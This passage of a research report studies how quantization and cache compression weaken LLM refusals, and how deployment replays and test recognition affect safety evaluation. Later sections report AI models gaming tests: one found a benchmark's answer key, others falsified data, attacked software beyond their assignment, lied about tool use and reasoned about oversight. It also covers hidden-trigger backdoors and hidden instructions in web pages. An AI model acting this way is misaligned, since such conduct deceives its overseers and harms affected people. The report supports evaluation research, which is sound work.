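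The size of Qwen's shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of the replies by hand and estimated a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Many replies had hit the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as safe.

### Is it the rounding or just the disturbance?

Quantizing a model to 4 bits is one of many ways to change its weights by the same amount. Perhaps any change of that size makes Llama more cautious and Qwen less so. If so, a developer could predict the direction of the shift from the model alone, whichever method the packager used.

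To find out, Kaya treated the 4-bit copy as the original weights plus an error, E, and built versions of each model with other errors. One used −E, which moved every weight the same distance in the opposite direction. Others used half or twice E. Six more used random errors of the same size as E, made either by shuffling E within small groups of weights or by drawing random numbers. The table gives the change in compliance for the two cases in which the 4-bit copy had shifted.

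| Error added to the original | Qwen 2.5 3B, opening supplied (pp) | Llama 3.2 3B, whole reply (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| −E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| E (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The estimates for −E have the opposite sign to those for E, and the estimates for the random errors average close to zero. If only the size of the error mattered, −E and the random errors would have shifted each model the same way as E. Whether refusals rise or fall therefore seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, so a different 4-bit copy of the same model could move them the other way.

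The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's six random versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three made by shuffling averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift. The distribution of the errors may therefore contribute to the shift, apart from their exact arrangement. Also, neither result for −E is significant on its own, though each differs clearly from the result for E.

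The version of Llama with half the error should worry packagers who rely on capability checks. Its ability to predict text barely fell, by about one-eighth as much as the real 4-bit copy's, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

### Same method, different result

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their results disagree. In Kadadekar's test, direct refusal fell by 23 points in the AWQ copy and 21 points in the GPTQ copy. In Kaya's test with disguised requests, the AWQ copy hardly changed and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. The studies used different quantization software, prompts and scores, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

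Some of the variation could come from the copies themselves. If the pattern of errors matters, two GPTQ copies made with different programs or calibration data can behave differently. Singh found that changing only the sample of calibration text reversed the accuracy ranking of GPTQ and AWQ in 5 of 8 comparisons. Refusal may be no more stable than accuracy.

Earlier work also gives no consistent safety ranking of quantization methods. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 versions of four models, quantized with six methods. No method was safest across all the benchmarks, precisions and models. AWQ was among the methods that did well at 4 bits, but four of the five AWQ copies in Kadadekar's study failed.

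Some methods also train the model during or after compression, which adds a separate risk. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compressed Llama 2 7B with AQLM, a method that includes some fine-tuning. The 4-bit copy failed on 18.5% of harmful requests when fine-tuned on ten ordinary examples and 77.4% when fine-tuned on ten harmful ones, compared with 0.3% for the original model. With QLoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a compressed model, the failure rate was 42.3% even with harmless examples.

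Rounding does not account for all of the loss in safety. Fraser and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a control in which the model went through the same process, including the quantization, on text it had written itself. Safety fell far less in the control, so the new training data seemed to cause most of the loss. Someone who downloads a copy that a packager both compressed and fine-tuned should treat it as a different model.

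Most of these tests were in English. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in English, Korean and Arabic, and found that quantization weakened safety more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Someone packaging a quantized model for Korean users therefore can't rely on an English test. Tests that only check whether a model refuses harmful requests would also miss biased answers, which Rath and Maliakkal (2026) studied in compressed models in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*.

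### Rounding and temperature together

The home user in the opening case runs a 4-bit copy at temperature 1, while the developer tested a 16-bit copy at temperature 0. Even if the lower precision and the higher temperature are each harmless alone, they could be harmful together.

Readers can easily confuse the effects of compression and sampling in Chen and colleagues' results. Their AWQ copy of Llama 2 failed on 42.4% of harmful requests, compared with 0.3% for the original. But they tested the AWQ copy with altered sampling settings, under which the original failed on 29.8%. Compression therefore accounts for 12.6 points of the difference, and the change in sampling for the other 29.5. The 8-bit copy failed on 39.1%, nearly as many as the 4-bit one, so Kaya's reassuring results for 8 bits do not hold for every model and test.

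*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures from 0 to 1, using six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy complied with harmful requests no more often than the original. The clearest exception was SmolLM3 3B, which already had the weakest safeguards. Its failure rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

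Prasad and Pal found that the combined effect of compression and a higher temperature on a model's failure rate was usually no greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often smaller. If compression alone raises the failure rate by 4 points and a higher temperature alone raises it by 3, both together would usually raise it by no more than 7. A developer that has tested a 4-bit copy at temperature 0 and the original at temperature 1 therefore has some basis for estimating the failure rate of the 4-bit copy at temperature 1. The estimate would be rough, because the developer's model may be an exception to this pattern.

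All the study's 4-bit copies used AWQ and all its 8-bit copies used GPTQ, so its results cannot separate the effect of the number of bits from that of the method. The study also included no GGUF copies, a gap that matters for home users.

The same temperature may also affect a copy and its original differently. *TempQuant* (2026), a study of mathematical ability, found that the temperature at which a compressed model best reproduces its original varies from model to model. The study did not measure refusals, but if the pattern carries over, running both versions at temperature 1 would not necessarily make their outputs equally random.

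### The most common local format

Q4_K_M, the format on nearly half of the exposed machines in SentinelLABS's scan, has the most reassuring test results of the 4-bit formats. None of the six Q4_K_M copies Kadadekar tested changed by more than 2.7 points on judged refusal. Kaya tested the format on the two models whose standard 4-bit copies had shifted, and neither model's compliance changed significantly (−1.2 points for Qwen and +2.5 for Llama).

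The extra half bit per weight does not explain this, because Kaya also made a 5-bit copy of Qwen in a different format, and its compliance rose by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M may round weights in a way that happens to preserve refusals, or the result for these particular copies may be due to chance.

For someone running a small model in English, the best guess is that an ordinary Q4_K_M copy refuses about as often as the original, but the evidence is limited by sample size. Kadadekar's published changes in direct refusal are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each copy answered 220 prompts and that a 2.7-point change is a difference of six prompts. In Kaya's tests, a Q4_K_M copy and its original got different labels on 12% to 16% of prompts. With that much disagreement, the margin of error for 220 prompts is about 5 points either way, so a true 5-point rise in a model's failure rate could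 easily have gone unnoticed.

An increase of 3 percentage points is minor for a model that already complies with 45% of disguised requests, but it would more than double the 2.5% failure rate in the example in the Background section.

By Singh's formula, a tester needs between about 1,900 and 2,500 prompts to show that a copy's rate is within 2 points of the original's if the two versions disagree on 12% to 16% of prompts. The number needed falls as disagreement falls, but AdvBench's 520 prompts would be enough only if the versions disagreed on less than about 3.4% of them. Disagreement that low may be realistic for blunt requests that both versions firmly refuse.

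Both studies also tested only models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 4 31B is more than four times that size. Larger models may well tolerate rounding better. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies also did not use an importance matrix, an option that lets llama.cpp take calibration data into account. Copies made with one have a different pattern of errors but are still called Q4_K_M.

### A compressed working memory

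Hosts can also compress the KV cache, which is never indicated in the name of a download. The cache holds two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that the model does not have to process the whole conversation again at every step. In a long conversation, it can take up more memory than anything else. A host can save memory by rounding the numbers in the cache while leaving the weights at 16 bits. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) describes this practice as a production default in widely used serving programs. A user who sends requests over the internet has no direct way to see whether a host does this.

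They compressed the caches of eleven models and counted how many requests each model refused before compression but complied with afterward. The table gives some of their results on AdvBench.

| Model | Bits per number in the cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0.8% |
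| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% |

A host could compress Gemma's cache to 3 bits with almost no effect on refusals, but compressing it to 2 bits could eliminate nearly all of them. Compressing Qwen's cache to 4 bits could give a very different result.

Mistral's result is probably more worrying than Qwen's 90.3%. Mistral lost about one refusal in seven while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%, so a quality check might miss the change. Qwen's ability to predict text had already collapsed at 6 bits, and a host that ran any quality check would have noticed. Some of Qwen's lost refusals may also be garbled text that the judge did not recognise as a refusal.

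The measure also counts refusals that became compliance but not the reverse, so a cache that changed borderline replies equally in both directions would still show some loss. This could account for a small figure such as Llama's 0.8%, but hardly for the larger ones.

Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the problem in the rounding example, where one large number makes the allowed values coarser for the rest. In some models, the numbers that carry the signal to refuse are small and share a scale with much larger ones, so rounding erases them. Giving each small group of numbers its own scale restores most refusals in these models. It cut Gemma's loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. It barely helped Qwen, but keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits cut Qwen's loss from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more memory.

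Most of these experiments simulated the compression, but the researchers also tested vLLM, a popular serving program, with its own 8-bit options. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one option and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with the simulated 8-bit cache. The vLLM options are floating-point formats, which use some of their bits to cover a wide range. In the worse of the two, the only values from 1 to 2 are 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. A host that reports only an "8-bit cache" therefore omits the format, which may affect the failure rate.

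### One model name, many hosts

Several companies may offer the same open model, each with its own precision, cache, chat template and software. A customer can compare a host's version with the original by collecting replies from both. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for this comparison.

The tester sends about 25 prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the model, using the same sampling settings, and collects about ten replies to each prompt. The test then counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If the host runs the original model, a reply from the host should match a reference reply about as well as two reference replies match each other. If replies from the same source match noticeably better than replies from different sources, the host is running something different. In trials with known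 alterations, including quantization, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 combinations of host and Llama model. In 11 of them, the replies differed from those of the weights Meta had released. At the test's 5% error rate, one or two false alarms would be expected, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. In some cases, the replies differed from those of Meta's weights by more than a different model's would have. Hosts have had more than two years to change their systems since then, so 11 in 31 is not a reliable estimate of the current rate. The method is still useful, and each check cost less than a dollar.

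A flagged host is not necessarily less safe, because the test detects any change in the distribution of replies, including a watermark. The study also used passages from Wikipedia as prompts. A customer worried about refusals can use harmful requests instead and have a judge label the same replies.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) ran Gao and colleagues' test on three unofficial resellers of commercial models, with prompts that included two collections of harmful requests. At one reseller, the replies sold as coming from GPT-5 differed from the official model's on science and mathematics questions. The paper also warns that passing the test does not certify a service, since the test covers only the prompts that someone tried. A host could also pass the test and start compressing its cache afterward.

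### People who can remove the safeguards

An obvious objection to testing refusals on local copies is that anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing or download a copy that someone else has already altered. Kaya accepts this, and describes the test with supplied openings as a way to measure how firmly a model refuses, not as a realistic attack on local weights. If a person who wants a dangerous answer can remove the safeguards, measuring whether rounding has weakened them by 6 points seems pointless.

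The objection is right about malicious users who hold the weights. They can remove the model's safeguards, so its refusal rate, whether at 4 bits or 16, doesn't limit what they can get from it. A government deciding whether releasing a model's weights would help people build weapons should look at what the model can do once someone has removed those safeguards. In the earlier hypothetical example of ordinary and uncensored hosts, total harm would rise by only about 1% if compression doubled the compliance rate on the ordinary hosts.

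Most people who run a local copy have not altered it and don't want to. A teenager in distress may ask a model on the family computer about ways to self-harm. If the 16-bit original would have refused and suggested someone to call, but the 4-bit copy answers the question, the teenager has been harmed by an unintended effect of rounding the model's weights. This is true even if a determined attacker could have got the same answer elsewhere.

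The person who sends a dangerous request also often doesn't control the model's weights. When a company builds a customer-service product on a 4-bit copy, its customers can type what they like but cannot retrain the model. Someone can also hide instructions in a web page or an email that the product will read. The company relies on the copy to resist both dangerous requests and hidden instructions, but a refusal test of the original model is weak evidence that the copy will do so if quantization has changed its behavior.

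A shift toward more refusals also affects ordinary users. The 4-bit Llama refused more harmless requests that resembled an attack, which is a nuisance for a novelist or a security student but doesn't stop someone who has retrained the model. A packager can find both kinds of shift, on behalf of everyone who downloads the copy, by sending the same harmful and harmless prompts to the copy and the original before publishing.

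## Replaying real conversations and the problem of models recognising tests

A developer that runs a popular chat service already has millions of real prompts it can use to test a new model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model answers messages that people sent to its predecessor. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compared forecasts for three models with what the models did after release.

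### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply. The old model's earlier replies stay in the history.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and a judge model labels every reply. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
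5. After release, the same judge labels real replies from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

In the transport formula, z is now the whole conversation so far. Random sampling weights each kind of conversation by how often it occurs, so nobody has to divide the prompts into classes or estimate how common each class is. But the weights come from the old model's users, so they will be wrong if the new model's answers lead people to ask different follow-up questions.

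Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, then improved the method and filed new forecasts after release, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use these later forecasts, which hindsight could not have shaped.

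### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tested how well the replay predicted whether a problem would get better or worse in the next model. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the hard prompts 7 (54%).

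Extremism accounts for part of the gap. None of the models gave an extremist reply to the hard prompts, so that test predicted no change in extremism for any of the three releases and was wrong each time. On the other ten changes, the replay was right nine times and the hard prompts seven. A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, large and small, the replay predicted 20 correctly and the hard prompts 16.

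The replay also forecasts rates of misbehaviour, which the hard prompts do not do directly. Across 60 forecasts for the three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about 0.88 for the replay's forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates, which the company could have looked up without running the new model.

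The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Replay forecast | GPT-5.2's old rate | Actual GPT-5.4 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

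The team had registered the hypothesis that the replay would beat the old rates overall, scoring each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The results did not support the hypothesis: the replay did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The replay had at first come out ahead on average because the team had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a poorer guide.

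Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of behaviour that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the replay, because the old rate's error is the size of the change, so selecting large changes selects the cases where the old rate does worst. For the nine kinds that changed less, the replay was closer only three times. Large changes matter more to a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the old rates cannot predict them. But a replay is harder to act on if it also raises false alarms about stable behaviours.

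The typical error was modest. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, so if the forecast was 10 per 100,000, the actual rate would typically be about 7 or 15. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Using GPT-5.2's old rate as the forecast would have been closer, too low by a factor of 3.2.

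Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replaying conversations can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later found it by running the automated audit on a replay for that model. But finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how often the audit would miss a rarer one.

### The test environment and the mix of prompts

To find out why forecasts went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates for each kind of misbehaviour:

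- A, the new model's rate in a replay of the old model's conversations
- B, the new model's rate in a replay of its own conversations
- C, the new model's actual rate after release

The forecast is A, and its error is A/C, which equals A/B × B/C. A and B come from the same model and the same software, so A/B measures the effect of using the old model's conversations. B and C come from the same model and the same kind of conversation, so B/C measures the effect of the test environment. These effects can cancel out. For example, if the test environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

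Differences between the replay and deployment environments caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search in a replay may not return the same results as in the original conversation. Calculator hacking depends on how the model uses its browser, so a small difference in tools could suppress it. OpenAI used the right model weights and real prompts, but one mismatch in the rest of the configuration still produced an error larger than any effect of the prompts.

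The result for prompts comes from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, neighbouring versions of one product released a few months apart, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying it to a model with very different abilities. Even under a single model, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more over time than it did between neighbouring models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the system prompt. Williams and colleagues now think it would have been better to sample only the most recent traffic.

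Tools matter even more for coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. A developer cannot run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it deletes something. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tool results, and tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell a replayed task from the real one. When the simulator had no extra resources, GPT-5.4 mistook the replay for the real task only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

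### Public conversations as a substitute

Few outsiders can replay ChatGPT traffic, because the conversations are private. WildChat is a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which would misbehave more, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

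That is accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to check a claim such as "fewer than 3 in 100,000". Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tool use and long tasks. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

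A real outsider would probably get somewhat worse results than these. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models inside OpenAI's own safety software, and the judge could read each model's private reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

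Outsiders can partly make up for this when a model's weights are public. Anyone can replay WildChat on a 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 at temperature 1 with no system prompt, and no company has logs from home computers that would give a better mix of prompts. Nobody has checked how accurate this kind of forecast would be. The factor of 2.44 comes from comparing one chat service with another, and people may use a private model at home for things they would not type into a website that publishes their conversations.

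### Traffic that the replay left out

The 1.3 million conversations came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, the coding tool Codex, and all API traffic. The separate experiment with coding agents used only tasks from OpenAI's staff.

The forecasts therefore cover only the developer's own product, the narrowest of the possible targets, and not the system prompts and scaffolds that operators add through the API. Even within that product, they may miss the most sensitive conversations if people with something to hide are more likely to use a temporary chat or refuse to share their data.

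Replaying conversations also cannot reliably detect rare failures, because the sample may not contain any. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of a failure that happens once in ten million, yet a service that handled a billion conversations would produce about 100 of them. New kinds of misbehaviour can be ruled out only at rates higher than one in 200,000. An audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds, but this rules out only those that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if the audit never overlooks something that appears ten times or more. Hard prompts and attacks by expert testers are still better tools for very rare failures.

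### Can the model tell?

A model that recognises tests may answer the same request differently in a test and in real use. A selection diagram shows this as an arrow from S directly to the outcome, and reweighting the prompts cannot correct for it.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are to GPT-5.2. They collected its conversations from real traffic, a replay and ordinary tests, and had separate copies of GPT-5.2 label each one as a test or real use. Monitors also checked the model's reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it. The table gives the results as percentages of the conversations in each group.

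| Source | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replay | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Scheming tests (chances to deceive or sabotage) | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Reward-hacking tests (chances to cheat) | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

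The detector labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conversations as tests in every group of ordinary tests, including two not in the table. It relied mostly on crude clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with homework. A model that recognised tests as well as this detector, and behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, would look almost perfect before release and misbehave in about 95% of real conversations.

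The replay's clearest advantage over ordinary tests is that it was nearly as hard as real traffic for models to recognise as a test. Models even suspected a test slightly less often in the replay than in real traffic. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because real use contains more tool errors and other surprises, which prompt models to wonder whether they are being tested.

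The table also shows that a model can be able to recognise a test without thinking about being tested. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all AIME problems as tests when asked, but its reasoning almost never mentioned graders while it was solving them. The average for the scheming tests also hides large differences between sets of tasks. In one set about sabotaging safety research, which made up more than half of the sample, 43.7% of the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test. In eight of the other 14 sets, none of it did.

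A test can remain valid even if the model recognises it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment. If a student pastes a contest problem into ChatGPT, the model may well treat it as an exam question, just as it would in the test. The test still represents deployment as long as such tasks are equally common in both. A fake company with implausible email addresses makes the test less representative, because real users do not supply one.

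### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of how much the setting itself changes a model's behaviour. The tester gives the model the same tasks in two kinds of context, some that look like tests and others that look like ordinary use. If P_T is the rate of some behaviour in the test-like contexts and P_D the rate in the ordinary ones, the Evaluation Differential is

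ED = P_T − P_D.

Suppose a company will release a model only if the model schemes in at most 10% of relevant tasks after release. The model schemes in 5% of test tasks, which seems to meet the limit. But if the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20), or 25%.

Adding tasks to the usual kind of test, which averages scores across contexts, cannot reveal the ED. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One always shows the behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, so its ED is 100 points. The other shows it half the time in both, so its ED is zero. If the score weights the two contexts equally, both models get 50%, however many tasks the tester adds. To measure the ED, the tester has to report results for each context separately and score both by the same standard.

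Even when the ED is not zero, a success in a test proves that the model can do the task, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim about how often the model does the task becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false, as in the example. Nobody can calculate an ED for a test that has no counterpart in ordinary use, such as a scenario that experts invented to provoke sabotage.

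### Does recognition change what models do?

The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, the researchers had trained a model to scheme less and then altered its reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such thoughts. Because the researchers controlled the reasoning, the experiment shows that these thoughts caused the difference. It does not show how often the model would act covertly after release, since a test with those thoughts removed is still quite unlike ordinary use.

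Recognising a test can also distort a model's capability score. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, noticed how oddly specific the questions were, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Ordinary users' questions have no answer key, so the score on those items overstated how well the model does research.

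Other findings show that models recognise tests, but not that this changes their behaviour. Anthropic used a method that puts a model's internal activity into words, and found signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of the tasks in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that nobody measured how the model behaved on the same tasks in ordinary contexts. That comparison is still needed, and these figures are a good reason to run it.

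Test results are hard to interpret when a model often recognises that it is being tested, as with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research put the model in a simulated research task where it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment.

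Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated security exercises by the UK institute, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. The institute does not yet know whether this is the case, and points out that models in past incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

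OpenAI separates metagaming from "oversight gaming", in which the model acts on its thoughts about oversight in a way that undermines the test. A monitor assigns these labels by reading the model's reasoning, so they are interpretations and don't prove what caused the behaviour. An experiment that adds or removes the model's suspicion that it is being tested, like the one with Apollo, gives much stronger evidence of cause.

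### A replay that the model noticed more often

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and with Sol. It flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

This replay was less convincing to the model than the ChatGPT replay was to GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's tendency to mention tests in its reasoning. Metagaming was about as common in the replay as in production. When a judge had to pick the real task from a pair, it chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

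OpenAI then excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. Voiced suspicions are therefore unlikely to explain the drop. The result does not rule out suspicions that Astra did not write down, which are a concern because, according to the system card, Astra often reasons more briefly than Sol, sometimes does not reason at all, and has much more control over what its reasoning contains.

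The same change may affect the count of flags directly. OpenAI's monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details there. Because a replay's results depend on how accurately the judge labels them, some of the 53% drop could come from misbehaviour that was harder for the monitor to detect. Actions such as deleting files leave other traces, so this probably does not explain the whole drop.

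### A limit on what outside testing can show

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large an error a tester can make when they see only a model's replies. The paper compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless a prompt contains a hidden trigger. The trigger appears in a share ε of test prompts and a larger share δ of real ones, and it raises the unsafe model's failure rate by L. After release, the two models' failure rates differ by at least δL.

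The tester sends m prompts drawn at random from the test set. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them contains the trigger, and the two models look exactly alike. Whatever failure rate the tester then announces must be wrong by at least half of δL for one of the models, and so by at least a quarter of δL on average if both are equally likely. In the worst case, the expected error is therefore at least

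(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the tester uses 520 prompts, and the trigger appears in one in 10,000 test prompts but 20% of real ones. The unsafe model fails on half of the prompts with the trigger and on no others, so its failure rate is 10% after release. The formula gives an expected error of at least 2.4 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the 2.5% failure rate in the Background's example.

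The result is a worst case, and the proof does not show that any real model has such a trigger. For a tester who chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, Srivastava proves only a much smaller bound, (εL/4)(1 − mε), which in the same example is about a thousandth of a percentage point. Another proof uses cryptography to construct triggers that no practical search could find, but it assumes that whoever runs the deployment holds a secret key and uses it to activate them, which ordinary users do not do.

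The theorem also assumes that the tester has no access to real prompts, which isn't true of a replay. If 20% of real prompts contain the trigger, about 104 of 520 replayed prompts will too, and the unsafe model will fail on about half of those. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists more realistic tests among the possible remedies, along with limiting what models learn about tests during training and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested. Realistic tests have the advantage of working against any trigger that real conversations contain, even if nobody knows what it is.

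Replaying old conversations, even every one in the developer's logs, does not reveal behaviour whose trigger is absent from them. For example, a model could behave differently once a message mentions an event from after its release, or when it gets access to a tool that its predecessor never had.

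## Designing and reporting tests for stated settings

Neither a replay nor a list of hard prompts covers everything a model will meet after release, so a developer has to decide what it wants to claim before choosing which tests to run. Anthropic writes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Anyone who runs the model under other settings also needs to know which settings those evaluations covered.

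### What a test can support

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration | "The 16-bit original, at temperature 1 with our system prompt, fails on fewer than 1% of these requests" | Enough prompts of the stated kind, run under exactly that configuration |
| A weighted mix | "Across our app and our API, fewer than one reply in 1,000 is unsafe" | A failure rate for each combination of prompts and settings, and its share of use |
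| The worst configuration in a stated range | "No combination of these temperatures and formats fails on more than 3% of these requests" | A test of every combination, or a search that would probably have found a bad one |

When a test covers a weighted mix of settings, the error in the overall failure rate is smallest if each group's number of test prompts is proportional to its share of use times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's failure rate. In the transport formula's worked example, harmful prompts at default settings made up 0.8% of all use and had a failure rate of 2%, while those at stripped-down settings made up 2% of use and had a failure rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 harmful test prompts, this rule assigns about 880 to the stripped-down settings and gives a standard error of 29 per 100,000, compared with 36 for an even split. The tester doesn't know p in advance but can estimate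 it well enough from a small pilot.

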